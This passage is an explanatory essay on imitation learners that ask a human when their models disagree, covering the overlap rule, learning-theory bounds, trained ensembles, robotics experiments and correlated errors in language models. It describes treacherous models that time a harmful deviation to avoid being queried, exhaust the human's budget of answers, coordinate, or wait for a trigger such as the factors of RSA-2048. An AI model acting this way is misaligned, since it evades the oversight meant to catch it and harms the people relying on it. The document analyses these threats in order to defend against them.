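The imitator has only the models' predictions, not these labels. At every decision, three models agree and one differs, and each model is the one that differs exactly once, so before any answers arrive the imitator can't distinguish the third decision from the others.

Suppose the imitator asks whenever its models disagree. The first two answers eliminate Models 1 and 2. At the third decision, Model 3 and the true model disagree, and the answer eliminates Model 3. Only the true model is left, so the imitator needs three questions. michaelcohen pointed out that the decisions stop being symmetrical as answers come in, but he agreed with Christiano's conclusion. In general, the imitator asks at every decision up to the fatal one, where a single answer eliminates all the remaining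 false models. If N is 1,000 and the fatal decision is equally likely to come anywhere, it asks about 500 questions on average and 999 at most.

Choosing the questions more cleverly does not help much. Each time the imitator follows the majority without asking, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the decision is the fatal one. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, it must be ready to ask at 990 of the 1,000 decisions.

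| Rule, with N = 1,000 | Questions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule, α at or below 0.001 | About 500 on average, at most 999 | 0 |
| Top-weight rule, threshold form, δ below 0.5 | The same | 0 |
| Margin rule, ε = 0.999 | The same | 0 |
| Margin rule, ε = 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| Committee of two | About 1 | 99.8% |

At the fatal decision, a committee of two has about a 1 in 500 chance of including the true model, so it almost always agrees on the catastrophic action. It would need about 4,600 members, several times the number of models, to include the true model 99 percent of the time. The margin rule is safe only if the designers know that the harmful models hold 99.9 percent of the weight, and then the imitator must ask however large the lead is.

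The top-weight rule matches the overlap rule here because the models disagree at every decision and each question before the fatal one eliminates one model. If we mixed in another 100,000 decisions on which all the models agree, the overlap rule would need no extra questions, but the threshold form would ask an average of roughly 50,000 more before reaching the fatal decision.

### Would the false models err one at a time?

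michaelcohen's argument that early answers would eliminate false models in large groups was part of his reply to this example. If he is right, the number of questions grows at first only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. With Christiano's guess for w, even that logarithm is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers. The imitator would need much richer answers, such as paragraphs of text, or would have to learn most of what it knows about people from other data first.

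If only treacherous models still outweigh the true one when this phase ends, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the true model's weight, which michaelcohen expected to be far smaller than 1/w. He thought a number of questions proportional to this ratio would be acceptable.

He also expected many treacherous models to err together. Some moments offer far better opportunities than others, so programs with very different goals would often pick the same ones, and a single answer from the human would eliminate all the models that erred then. Treacherous models as a group would benefit from spreading their errors out, because that would exhaust the human's willingness to answer. But a model gains nothing by erring at a less valuable moment, so michaelcohen saw no reason for any of them to do so.

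Christiano doubted this, because a capable program would avoid a moment when the imitator was sure to ask. If many rivals were targeting the best moments, a less valuable moment with fewer rivals would be the better choice. If the human will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion capable treacherous models, the human should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. If the loss were smaller, one of the models would have missed an opportunity to act when the imitator would not have asked.

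michaelcohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard, because a treacherous turn triggers its own question as long as the true model is in the top set. A treacherous program that worked this out could only wait, in the hope that other programs would use up the questions and that the operators would then quietly raise α. This answers Christiano if the operators keep α low however many questions arrive. It doesn't if the human has a fixed budget.

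Another commenter, evhub, suggested that treacherous models might coordinate. michaelcohen answered that they act once and cannot influence one another, and that a model that broke the agreement would benefit from the others' restraint just as much as one that kept it. A third commenter, Ofer, noted that even without an agreement, a treacherous model might prefer another's success to near-certain failure for all of them. michaelcohen expected such models to have little weight.

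This reasoning is informal and concerns programs that nobody has written. Christiano said that the step from a logarithmic to a linear count would need its own theorem, since the safety of the approach would depend on it. michaelcohen agreed, but said the step might be hard to formalise except by writing his English argument as mathematics and calling it an assumption.

### A hundred extra bits

Christiano worried mainly about the ratio between the prior weights of a treacherous model and the intended one. For models about a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if specifying the intended model took 100 bits more than specifying an effective treacherous one, a difference of one ten-billionth of the total length. But each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the intended model would start with a weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. If the number of questions were proportional to this ratio,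 it would be about 10³⁰, and asking them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

michaelcohen reminded Christiano that a single treacherous model requires only one question, even if its weight is very large, so the ratio matters only if many treacherous models share that weight. Christiano replied that many would, because if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding bits to it produces about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are no longer than the intended one. michaelcohen accepted this.

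If the extra bits have no effect, however, the copies all err at the same moment, and one answer eliminates them all. The imitator needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions only if the copies use the bits to choose different moments, as 100 bits easily can. No imitator will ever face 2¹⁰⁰ decisions, so one that needed that many questions would in practice ask at every decision for as long as it ran.

There was also disagreement about whether the intended model is longer than a treacherous one. michaelcohen's best guess was that it is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. The part that computes the human's behavior should therefore be simpler on its own than the whole model.

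Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A direct simulation of a person may therefore be much longer than a treacherous program that contains an efficient way of working out a compact description of that person. One could try to give the honest model the same method, but Christiano considered that the hard part. If it worked, designers could use the simplest model and wouldn't need a rule for asking.

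### Learning without a single mistake

Learning theorists had studied the same problem more than a decade earlier. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must fall within a permitted error. Like an imitator that asks, the learner receives information only when it declines to predict. The true function must be among the candidates, but the situations can arrive in any order, so the framework suits learners whose own actions determine what they encounter next.

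Li and colleagues use a method they call enumeration when there are N candidates and the answers have no noise. It works like the overlap rule with every surviving model in the top set. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one candidate, so this happens at most N − 1 times.

How models generalise can matter much more than how many there are. In one example, a bar has n patrons, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. If the candidate models are linear formulas with d unknown coefficients, d answers are enough, although there are infinitely many such formulas.

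*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that no rule can guarantee fewer than N − 1 questions if, for every group of two or more candidates, some situation separates exactly one of them from the rest. Christiano's example meets this condition, and so do ordinary models. Suppose Ruth pays bills up to a fixed limit, which is one of the thousand whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $999. If her limit is $999 and the bills arrive in the order $1, $2, $3 and so on, each answer rules out only one limit, and the assistant asks 999 times. If the bills are of random size, as in the spending-limit game used for committees, a few questions are enough.

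So the number of questions can be high even without treacherous models, if events come in an unlucky order. In this case the assistant could avoid that by asking about bills that haven't arrived. A question about a $500 bill would halve the range, and ten questions chosen this way would identify the limit. Hypothetical questions wouldn't help an imitator in Christiano's example, because every decision there splits the models N − 1 to one.

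### When the answers are random

When the demonstrator's actions are random, the imitator must also estimate their probabilities. Li and colleagues calculate that learning the bias of a coin to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. Learning it to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence takes about 1,060 tosses.

They also treat the choice between two models that predict probabilities. If the two predictions differ by at most ε, the learner uses their average. Otherwise it says "I don't know", observes the outcome, and adds each model's squared error to a running total. After about (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such observations, the model with the lower total is very likely the right one. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, this takes about 4,600 questions. For k models, the number is of order

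(k/ε²) × ln(k/δ)

For a thousand models and the same settings, this comes to about 1.2 million, ignoring constants. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) obtains the same order for Bayesian models whose predictions can depend on the whole history, as those of demonstrator models do.

Cohen and colleagues' bound for the overlap rule depends on ε in a similar way. If the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most s, the expected number of questions at steps where that probability exceeds ε is at most s/ε². But when N models have equal weight and α is proportional to 1/N, s grows as N⁴, while the formula above grows only slightly faster than N. This suggests that much of the size of the overlap rule's bound is due to the proof rather than to the number of questions the problem requires.

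The guarantees are not equivalent. A learner with a permitted error of 0.1 may give a 10 percent chance to an action that Ruth would never take, whereas the overlap rule never gives an action a higher probability than she does, as long as her true model is in the top set. To match that protection with a total risk of 1 percent over 1,000 decisions, the first learner would need a permitted error of about 0.00001, which raises the number of questions to about 10¹⁴.

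Christiano thought that keeping the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's own would take at least on the order of 1/ε questions. michaelcohen doubted that it could be done with fewer, but hadn't convinced himself.

### Buying fewer questions with mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues study how many questions a learner can save if it may make a few mistakes. With N candidates and one permitted mistake, their learner follows the majority when fewer than √N candidates disagree with it, and asks otherwise. Each question before the mistake eliminates at least √N candidates, so there are at most √N such questions. After the mistake, only the candidates that disagreed with the majority remain, and there are fewer than √N of these. The learner then asks whenever any of them disagree. The total is at most 2√N questions, which a refinement lowers to about √(2N).

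With k permitted mistakes, the limit is (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)).

| Permitted mistakes | Questions, N = 1,000 | Questions, N = 2¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 63 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 30 | 32 billion |
| 9 | 20 | 10,240 |

A learner that always follows the majority of its remaining candidates needs no questions. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with N candidates makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 9 for a thousand candidates and 100 for 2¹⁰⁰. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) extends the argument to infinite lists. If the candidate at position i has weight 1/(i + 1)², the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true candidate's position.

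*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) improves on this method with an optimal algorithm that uses the finer structure of the candidates and also covers infinite classes. But in every version, the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, whether or not it asked, and an imitator that is never told about its mistakes could repeat them.

These savings are worthless if one mistake is fatal. In Christiano's example with a thousand models, only one model disagrees at each decision, so a learner permitted one mistake follows the majority, and its one mistake is the catastrophe. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning as the case in which a mistake has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. The wiki entry *Reliable prediction*, last edited in 2016, similarly objects that the bounds in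 most of learning theory are not good enough when a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe.

The trade works better when the mistakes can be confined to the harmless side. Suppose a bill can show any of 20 warning signs, and Ruth refuses every bill that shows at least one of the signs she cares about. The assistant doesn't know which signs those are. If it may never make a mistake, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of signs. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for problems of this form:

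1. If the bill shows a sign that Ruth is known to care about, refuse it.
2. If it shows only signs that she is known to ignore, pay it.
3. If it shows exactly one unsettled sign and none that she is known to care about, ask.
4. If it shows two or more unsettled signs, refuse it.

Each answer settles whether Ruth ignores one sign. A mistake settles this for at least two signs, because if Ruth would have paid a bill, she ignores every sign on it. The assistant therefore makes at most ten mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it asks at most 20 − 2M questions. Its only mistakes are refusals of bills that Ruth would have paid, so it never pays one that she would refuse. This requires that the assistant find out afterwards when a refusal was wrong, and that the designers know that refusing is the harmless error.

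### Asking a noisy expert

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner whose expert draws each answer from a probability distribution over actions. The learner tries to match the expert's most probable action rather than the whole distribution. In each situation, it calculates how far its current best model could differ from any other model that still fits the earlier answers. It asks the expert when a difference of that size could change which action is most probable. This resembles the overlap rule, but it ignores disagreements that would leave the most probable action unchanged.

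The assumptions are that the expert's true model is in the class and that the learner has a good method for fitting models to a stream of data. The results are simplest if the expert's most probable action always leads the runner-up by at least some margin ε. With N models, and ignoring constants, the learner then makes about ln(N)/ε more mistakes than the expert's best policy would, and the number of questions is about

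E × ln(N)/ε²

Here E is the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one has some model that is clearly wrong there but was nearly right in all the earlier ones. For linear models E is about the number of coefficients, and for N models it is at most N − 1. Christiano's example reaches that maximum because each false model can stay right until a different decision. With a thousand models and a deterministic expert, the formulas give about 7 mistakes and 6,900 questions.

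Those few mistakes would still be too many if one were fatal. The learner makes them because it acts before it asks, but an imitator could instead let the expert decide each time it asked. When the learner doesn't ask, every model that fits the data supports the same choice, and the true model very probably fits the data. An imitator that deferred in this way would therefore choose the expert's most probable action whenever it acted alone, except with a small probability that its designers can set.

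The number of questions is harder to reduce. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for T rounds on which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions has, in some case, an expected excess of at least √T mistakes. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks fewer than a thousand questions about a class of a thousand models can therefore expect at least a thousand excess mistakes in some case. A smaller quantity can replace E if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but an imitator's situations are not, because its actions change them.

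For imitation over repeated episodes, they prove that the learner needs the expert's margin to be large only in situations that the expert's best policy would reach. For example, a good driver may be unsure what to do in a skid but rarely gets into one. They also show that when experts are noisy, a learner that can't ask needs about 2^H recorded demonstrations for some tasks of H steps. On a standard simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, their learner performed as well as methods that ask all the time, with significantly fewer questions.

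### Averages and catastrophes

Some recent results show that a learner can need far fewer questions than there are models, even without a margin. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that an interactive learner can come within ε of the expert's expected reward with a number of questions that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the natural logarithm is about 69. The candidates are value functions, which predict how much reward will follow each action. The proof assumes that the expert's value function is among them, but it doesn't assume that the learner has a set of policies containing the expert's.

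This doesn't contradict Christiano, because the goal is average reward over episodes that restart. A catastrophe in one episode in a thousand lowers the average by at most a thousandth of the achievable reward, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can ignore it. The bound on queries also grows as 1/ε⁴, so making the tolerance ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this averaging by scoring a learner on its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over 1,000 steps, a 99 percent chance of survival allows an average risk of only about 0.00001 per step, so even a few fatal mistakes in total count as failure. Their positive result applies to learnable classes, which include any finite list of N deterministic models, because majority voting makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

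Learnability in this sense can't be enough by itself. Suppose that Ruth refuses exactly one bill, and that paying that bill or refusing any other would be catastrophic. A learner allowed one mistake can pay every bill until it pays the wrong one, and then it has nothing more to learn. If no mistakes are allowed, it has to ask about nearly every bill, however many there are. The guarantee must therefore also rely on some connection between situations, such as a limit on how much the danger can change between similar ones.

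With a fixed list of models, the rate of asking can fall even if no such connection exists. For a thousand models, 999 questions are about a tenth of a percent of a million decisions. michaelcohen judged the overlap rule by this long-run share of decisions, not by the total number of questions, and considered it successful if treacherous models delayed their turns for long enough. But 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models that each err at a different time could force a question at every decision the imitator will ever face.

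## Whether trained ensembles can replace the posterior

The guarantees for the overlap rule assume that one of the models is exactly right and that the imitator knows every model's posterior weight. Engineers who build imitators usually can't meet either assumption. Instead, they train a few neural networks, called an *ensemble*, on the demonstrator's choices and make the imitator ask when the networks disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, the imitator doesn't ask.

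### When every model shares the error

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. Their proofs do not cover the case where some model is only approximately right.

Suppose Ruth refuses any invoice whose bank details have changed since last year, and none of the assistant's models uses bank details. When a forged invoice arrives under a familiar supplier's name with new bank details, every model predicts that she will pay it. The overlap is one, so the assistant pays without asking. Lowering α doesn't help, since it only admits more models that make the same prediction. Her answers about ordinary invoices don't help either, because the models already predict those correctly.

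Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. Part of this follows from taking the lowest probability across the top set, as long as that set includes the best model.

It is less clear that the best model would stay in the top set. The proof for the true model relies on Ruth's answers being random draws from that model's own predictions. Suppose instead that the best model, with prior weight w, never understates the probability of any of her choices by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The expected inverse of its weight can then grow by that factor with each answer. By the same supermartingale argument, the chance that it drops out of the top set within N answers is at most

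(α/w) × (1 + ε)^N

With 500 answers and the travel agency's α/w of 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of about eight in ten million, but an ε of 0.1 gives a number far above one, which is no limit. If Ruth ever does something to which the best model gave zero probability, that model's weight immediately falls to zero.

A trained ensemble has no value for α/w. Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on estimating w, the true model's prior weight, and nobody has written down the prior for neural networks.

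### One easy model or several

In the comments under michaelcohen's post, Evan Hubinger (evhub) and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether ordinary training could produce anything like a top set. Hubinger wrote that the post avoided the problem by assuming the imitator was a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection after another commenter explained that Bayes's rule represents the training process, which selects among models that may have goals of their own.

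Hubinger's remaining objection was that real training doesn't work like Bayes's rule. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which starts from random settings and makes many small adjustments that reduce the error. He described this as a local search that finds whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach. It resembles picking the single most likely model rather than keeping a ranked list. If that model is treacherous, a correct model elsewhere in the space doesn't help, because the search never reaches it. He expected engineers to prefer local search however much computing power they had, because weighing every model would always be less efficient.

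Kosoy replied that if gradient descent finds roughly the most likely model, running it from several random starting points, or adding noise to it, might find several of the most likely ones. The imitator could then check how well these networks agreed. She also suggested training a second network, for each prediction, to predict the opposite, and comparing how long the two took to train or how large their weights became. This would search deliberately for a model that disagrees, but it would need a new training run for every prediction. She acknowledged that none of these methods would have formal guarantees, but she attributed this to a general gap in the theory of deep learning, not to a flaw in this approach.

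Hubinger agreed that this was progress, but pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that they vary less as they get larger. If he is right, five networks trained from different random starts on Ruth's bills would probably all learn to trust familiar suppliers. A third commenter similarly worried that the networks share the biases built into their design, so they could all make the same strange errors and none might resemble the demonstrator, but still felt safer with an ensemble than with a single network.

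michaelcohen accepted the objection. He wrote that he claimed to solve the problem only "in theory", for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

He was more hopeful than Hubinger about advanced systems, however. He argued that a generally intelligent predictor has to consider several explanations at once, as people do when they ask a speaker which of two things they meant. Hubinger thought gradient descent could find a network that reasons this way, even though gradient descent does not itself consider several explanations. The competing explanations would then exist only inside one network, and a rule that compares the outputs of separate models would not detect them.

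Paul Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so a rule that runs many would increase the computation needed for every decision. Running a five-network ensemble is feasible, but it represents at most five models, so it would usually miss a model that has little weight and makes a different prediction.

### Training a predictor to abstain

Kosoy also proposed a method that needs only one network. The network learns to predict in a huge number of artificial environments, where the designers know the true probabilities, and it may decline to predict. Declining earns a reward of zero. A prediction earns

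1 − (1 − c) × maxₐ (p(a) + d) / (q(a) + d)

where p(a) is the predicted probability of action a, q(a) is the true one, and c and d are small numbers that the designers choose.

With c = 0.1 and d = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns the maximum, 0.1. If the true probability that someone goes to the Harbour is 0.60, predicting 0.65 earns 0.025 and predicting 0.70 loses 0.05. Giving a probability of 0.1 to an action the person never takes loses about 90, so the predictor should answer only when it puts the chance of such a mistake below about 1 in 900. Like the overlap rule, the formula penalises overestimates far more than underestimates.

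Hubinger objected that designers can't be sure the trained network is actually optimizing for this reward. Under the overlap rule, the true model must approve every action, but nothing checks a single network. Kosoy answered that designers could compare the network's performance in training with the best possible performance. If it ran without failure in n artificial environments, each for as long as it would later run in the real one, the chance of a failure in deployment would be roughly 1/n. She said this would require far too much training as it stood, but took it as a sign that a less demanding solution might exist.

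This reasoning fails if the network behaves badly only after a signal that training can't reproduce. Hubinger's example was RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. A network could behave well until its input included the factors, which testers couldn't supply in advance. Kosoy replied that her network would see only artificial data during training. If the real world is another draw from the same distribution, the network can't distinguish training from deployment.

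Hubinger doubted that a network trained this way could compete with systems that learn from the internet. He argued that successful designs owe much to the particular kinds of data found in our world, and that any system with access to real text can work out what year it is. But Kosoy thought artificial data might help, since deep learning needs a lot of data and designers can generate as much as they like.

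Kosoy argued that the main weakness of michaelcohen's approach was realizability, not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian reasoning. By realizability, she meant that designers can treat the real world as a sample from their prior. Hubinger eventually agreed under that definition, but seriously questioned whether the assumption would hold in practice.

### Ensembles that decide when a robot needs help

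Most experiments with trained ensembles come from robotics. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda and colleagues handed control to the expert when their networks disagreed or when the learner's action was too far from the expert's. Cohen and colleagues note that this method queries the expert extensively, because it needs the expert's action for comparison even when the learner acts. It therefore reduces expert takeovers more than it reduces queries.

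In 2021 Hoque and colleagues observed that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than to be interrupted at scattered times. Their robot, trained with LazyDAgger, starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often. With their next method, ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks in two kinds of state. *Physical AI* describes these as novel states, which the robot recognises when the networks in an ensemble disagree, and risky states, where it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The risk trigger can work even when all the networks agree, but only if the risk estimate is accurate.

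*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives two driving examples of how ensemble disagreement can fail. In one, the car in front suddenly turns right. The human supervisor believes the learner needs help, but the variance of its proposed actions stays below the threshold and a safety violation follows. In the other, a proficient learner is handling a curve correctly, but the variance triggers a request for help. These are two selected moments in a simulator, so they show that both errors happen but not how often.

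The method tested in that paper, AIM, trains a network to predict when a human would intervene:

1. A human supervises some drives and takes over when necessary.
2. In situations where the human took over, the network learns a score of −1 for the human's action, and +1 for the learner's action if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount.
3. A second training signal spreads high scores back to earlier situations, so that the robot can ask before a mistake happens.
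4. The robot asks when the score for its intended action is above a threshold.

As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ from the human's, and it asks less often. According to the paper, AIM did about 40 percent better than ThriftyDAgger on human takeover and learning efficiency. But the score comes from situations the human has already handled and situations that lead to them. In a dangerous situation unlike any of these, AIM depends on its network generalising correctly, as an ensemble does.

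### A direct comparison with measuring novelty

An imitator can also ask when a situation is unfamiliar, whatever its models predict. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* tests this idea against ensembles. Its method, CRSAIL, measures the distance from the robot's current state to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled. The robot asks the expert when this distance is above a threshold.

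The paper used three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The expert was a trained program. The two rival methods each used five networks. Every method started from recordings of the expert, with five sets of recordings at each of five sizes, for 25 runs per task. A run counted as reaching expert level if its average reward over 100 test episodes was at least 95 percent of the expert's.

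| Task | Reason to ask | Runs reaching expert level, out of 25 | Questions, compared with asking at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | Ensemble disagreement (EnsembleDAgger) | 22 | 10.0% |
| | Disagreement or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 22 | 9.8% |
| | Distance from labelled states (CRSAIL) | 25 | 3.4% |
| Pushing | Ensemble disagreement | 25 | 54.2% |
| | Disagreement or risk | 17 | 64.5% |
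| | Distance from labelled states | 25 | 28.3% |
| Hopping | Ensemble disagreement | 25 | 86.2% |
| | Disagreement or risk | 22 | 27.6% |
| | Distance from labelled states | 24 | 36.7% |

In the hopping task, pure ensemble disagreement saved almost no questions. The paper's general explanation is that disagreement over actions reflects both ignorance and randomness, including cases where several actions are equally good. With unlimited data, networks that all learn the average action would converge on it, so randomness would no longer cause disagreement. In a short run with little data, randomness may still make them disagree.

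ThriftyDAgger asked far fewer questions in the hopping task, but it did worse at pushing when it started with more recordings. All five runs reached expert level with 1,000 recorded states, but only one did with 20,000. The method aims for a fixed rate of asking, here 40 percent, and the paper suggests that a higher rate could help but would undo most of the reduction in questions.

CRSAIL did worse than ThriftyDAgger on questions in the hopping task. The expert in that task usually falls after a few hops, so a state's similarity to those in the expert's recordings is a poor guide to whether it is safe.

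The number that sets CRSAIL's threshold is supposed to correspond to a rate of asking. The experimenters set it to 93 or 95 percent, but the method asked at between 3 and 37 percent of steps. The guarantee holds only if later states resemble those used for calibration, and the paper acknowledges that they don't, because the learner keeps changing. When the experimenters recalibrated during training, the rate of asking stopped falling, so they calibrated only once.

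These results show how many questions each method needs to match the expert's average reward, but almost nothing about rare disasters. The expert succeeded on the pendulum only about 90 percent of the time, so a learner with 95 percent of the expert's average reward could fail about one time in seven. A learner that passed all 100 test episodes could still have a failure rate of 3 percent, since a learner that fails that often has about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes would take about 30,000 episodes to detect with 95 percent confidence.

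CRSAIL also lets the learner finish each episode before asking the expert anything. This is convenient in a simulator, but it can't prevent irreversible harm during the episode.

### One network that disagrees with itself

Some newer robots don't use an ensemble. In *WISER-RL* (2026), the robot's policy randomly samples short sequences of movements, and the system estimates how different two independent samples tend to be. It smooths this score over time, and when the score first crosses a threshold, the language model GPT takes control for the rest of the episode. The median score fell from roughly 0.8 in the first round of training to 0.6 in the ninth, as the policy improved.

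This test draws two actions and compares them, so it counts randomness as disagreement. A robot that has learned two equally good ways to pick up a cup would keep a high score forever, while one that always makes the same mistake would score zero. In the experiment, the trigger flagged failing episodes early in training, from about step 50 onwards, but it also flagged some later episodes in which the robot succeeded, which is the first problem. The consistent mistake is the dangerous problem, and a score based on a single policy cannot detect it.

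A robot can also learn directly when asking is worthwhile. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained an exploring robot to alert a human supervisor. In simulation, the learned policy beat fixed thresholds, a score-based rule and LinUCB, a standard algorithm that balances estimated benefit against uncertainty. The robot asked more often where it expected human help to be more useful. In a study with a physical robot, the policy also improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload.

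However, people trusted the threshold-based alerts slightly more, probably because they came at predictable moments, such as when the robot stopped. Trust matters for any rule that relies on a human's willingness to answer. The study measured how well the robot explored, so, like the others, it can't show whether the robot would ask before a rare and harmful action.

### How often separate models make the same mistake

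Hubinger's prediction that trained networks make similar errors can be tested on language models, because many companies have trained them separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two other studies measured the similarity of models' errors in other ways.

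| Study | Models | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM questions | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% if they chose at random |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face questions | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% if they chose at random |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 | Same wrong answer among the models that fail | 87% | |
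| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 3 | Correlation between forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |

The random baselines are probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated test-takers would also tend to choose them. An imitator won't ask if its models share a wrong answer, whatever the reason they share it.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, each factor added about 7 percentage points. Accuracy mattered even more on HELM. By the regression's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60 percent for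 average models. This fits Hubinger's expectation that larger networks would vary less. It isn't a direct test, because nobody retrained one network from different random starts, but networks retrained that way have even more in common than models from different companies.

Models can also be similar for no visible reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An imitator that used them as its ensemble would have been wrong on more than a fifth of the questions without detecting any disagreement.

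*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 on the 414 questions left after removing those whose answers might have been in the training data. If forecasters' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance between their forecasts is on average 1 − ρ times the variance of each forecaster's errors. At 0.77 that is 23 percent, so an estimate of squared error based on the forecasters' disagreement would be too low by a factor of more than four.

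Some of this correlation comes from chance, because even perfect forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Earlier research found a much lower correlation for human forecasters, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

### A majority vote and a single dissenter

In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover this knowledge, so improving reliability requires better models or access to sources.

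An imitator that can ask has an easier task, because it only needs to detect that its models disagree, not work out which one is right. If it acted only when all 15 models agreed, it would answer at most 1.6 percent of the questions wrongly, about a tenth of the majority's error rate. So even when models share most of their errors, asking about any disagreement can catch nearly all the mistakes. A rule that follows the majority, or asks only when the weight is closely split, loses most of that benefit.

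The saving in human time is smaller. The majority was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, and on at least 14.1 percent some model disagreed with it and was right. The imitator would therefore ask the human about at least 14 percent of the questions, and probably many more, because disagreement from one weak model is enough to make it ask. A Bayesian imitator would eventually drop such a model from its top set, but an ensemble that weights its members equally keeps it unless the designers retrain or remove it.

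That 98.4 percent also depends on having 15 models, and some of the lone correct answers may be lucky guesses. It is an average over a whole test, so it can't be assumed to hold in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Kim and colleagues show the effect of agreement among models in a simulated job market, where each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Not all of this is shared error, since firms should agree to some extent that certain applicants are weak. But if all the models misjudge an applicant, no firm will correct the mistake.

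They also found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. When designers replace a human such as Ruth with a language model, the substitute could therefore confirm an imitator's errors even if the imitator asked at the right moment.

These measurements all concern ordinary errors, which a model makes because it hasn't learned the right answer. A treacherous model would have learned the right answer and would give it, so it would look accurate on all these tests. Several such models would count as independent if their few ordinary errors differed, even if they were all going to make the same harmful prediction at the same moment.
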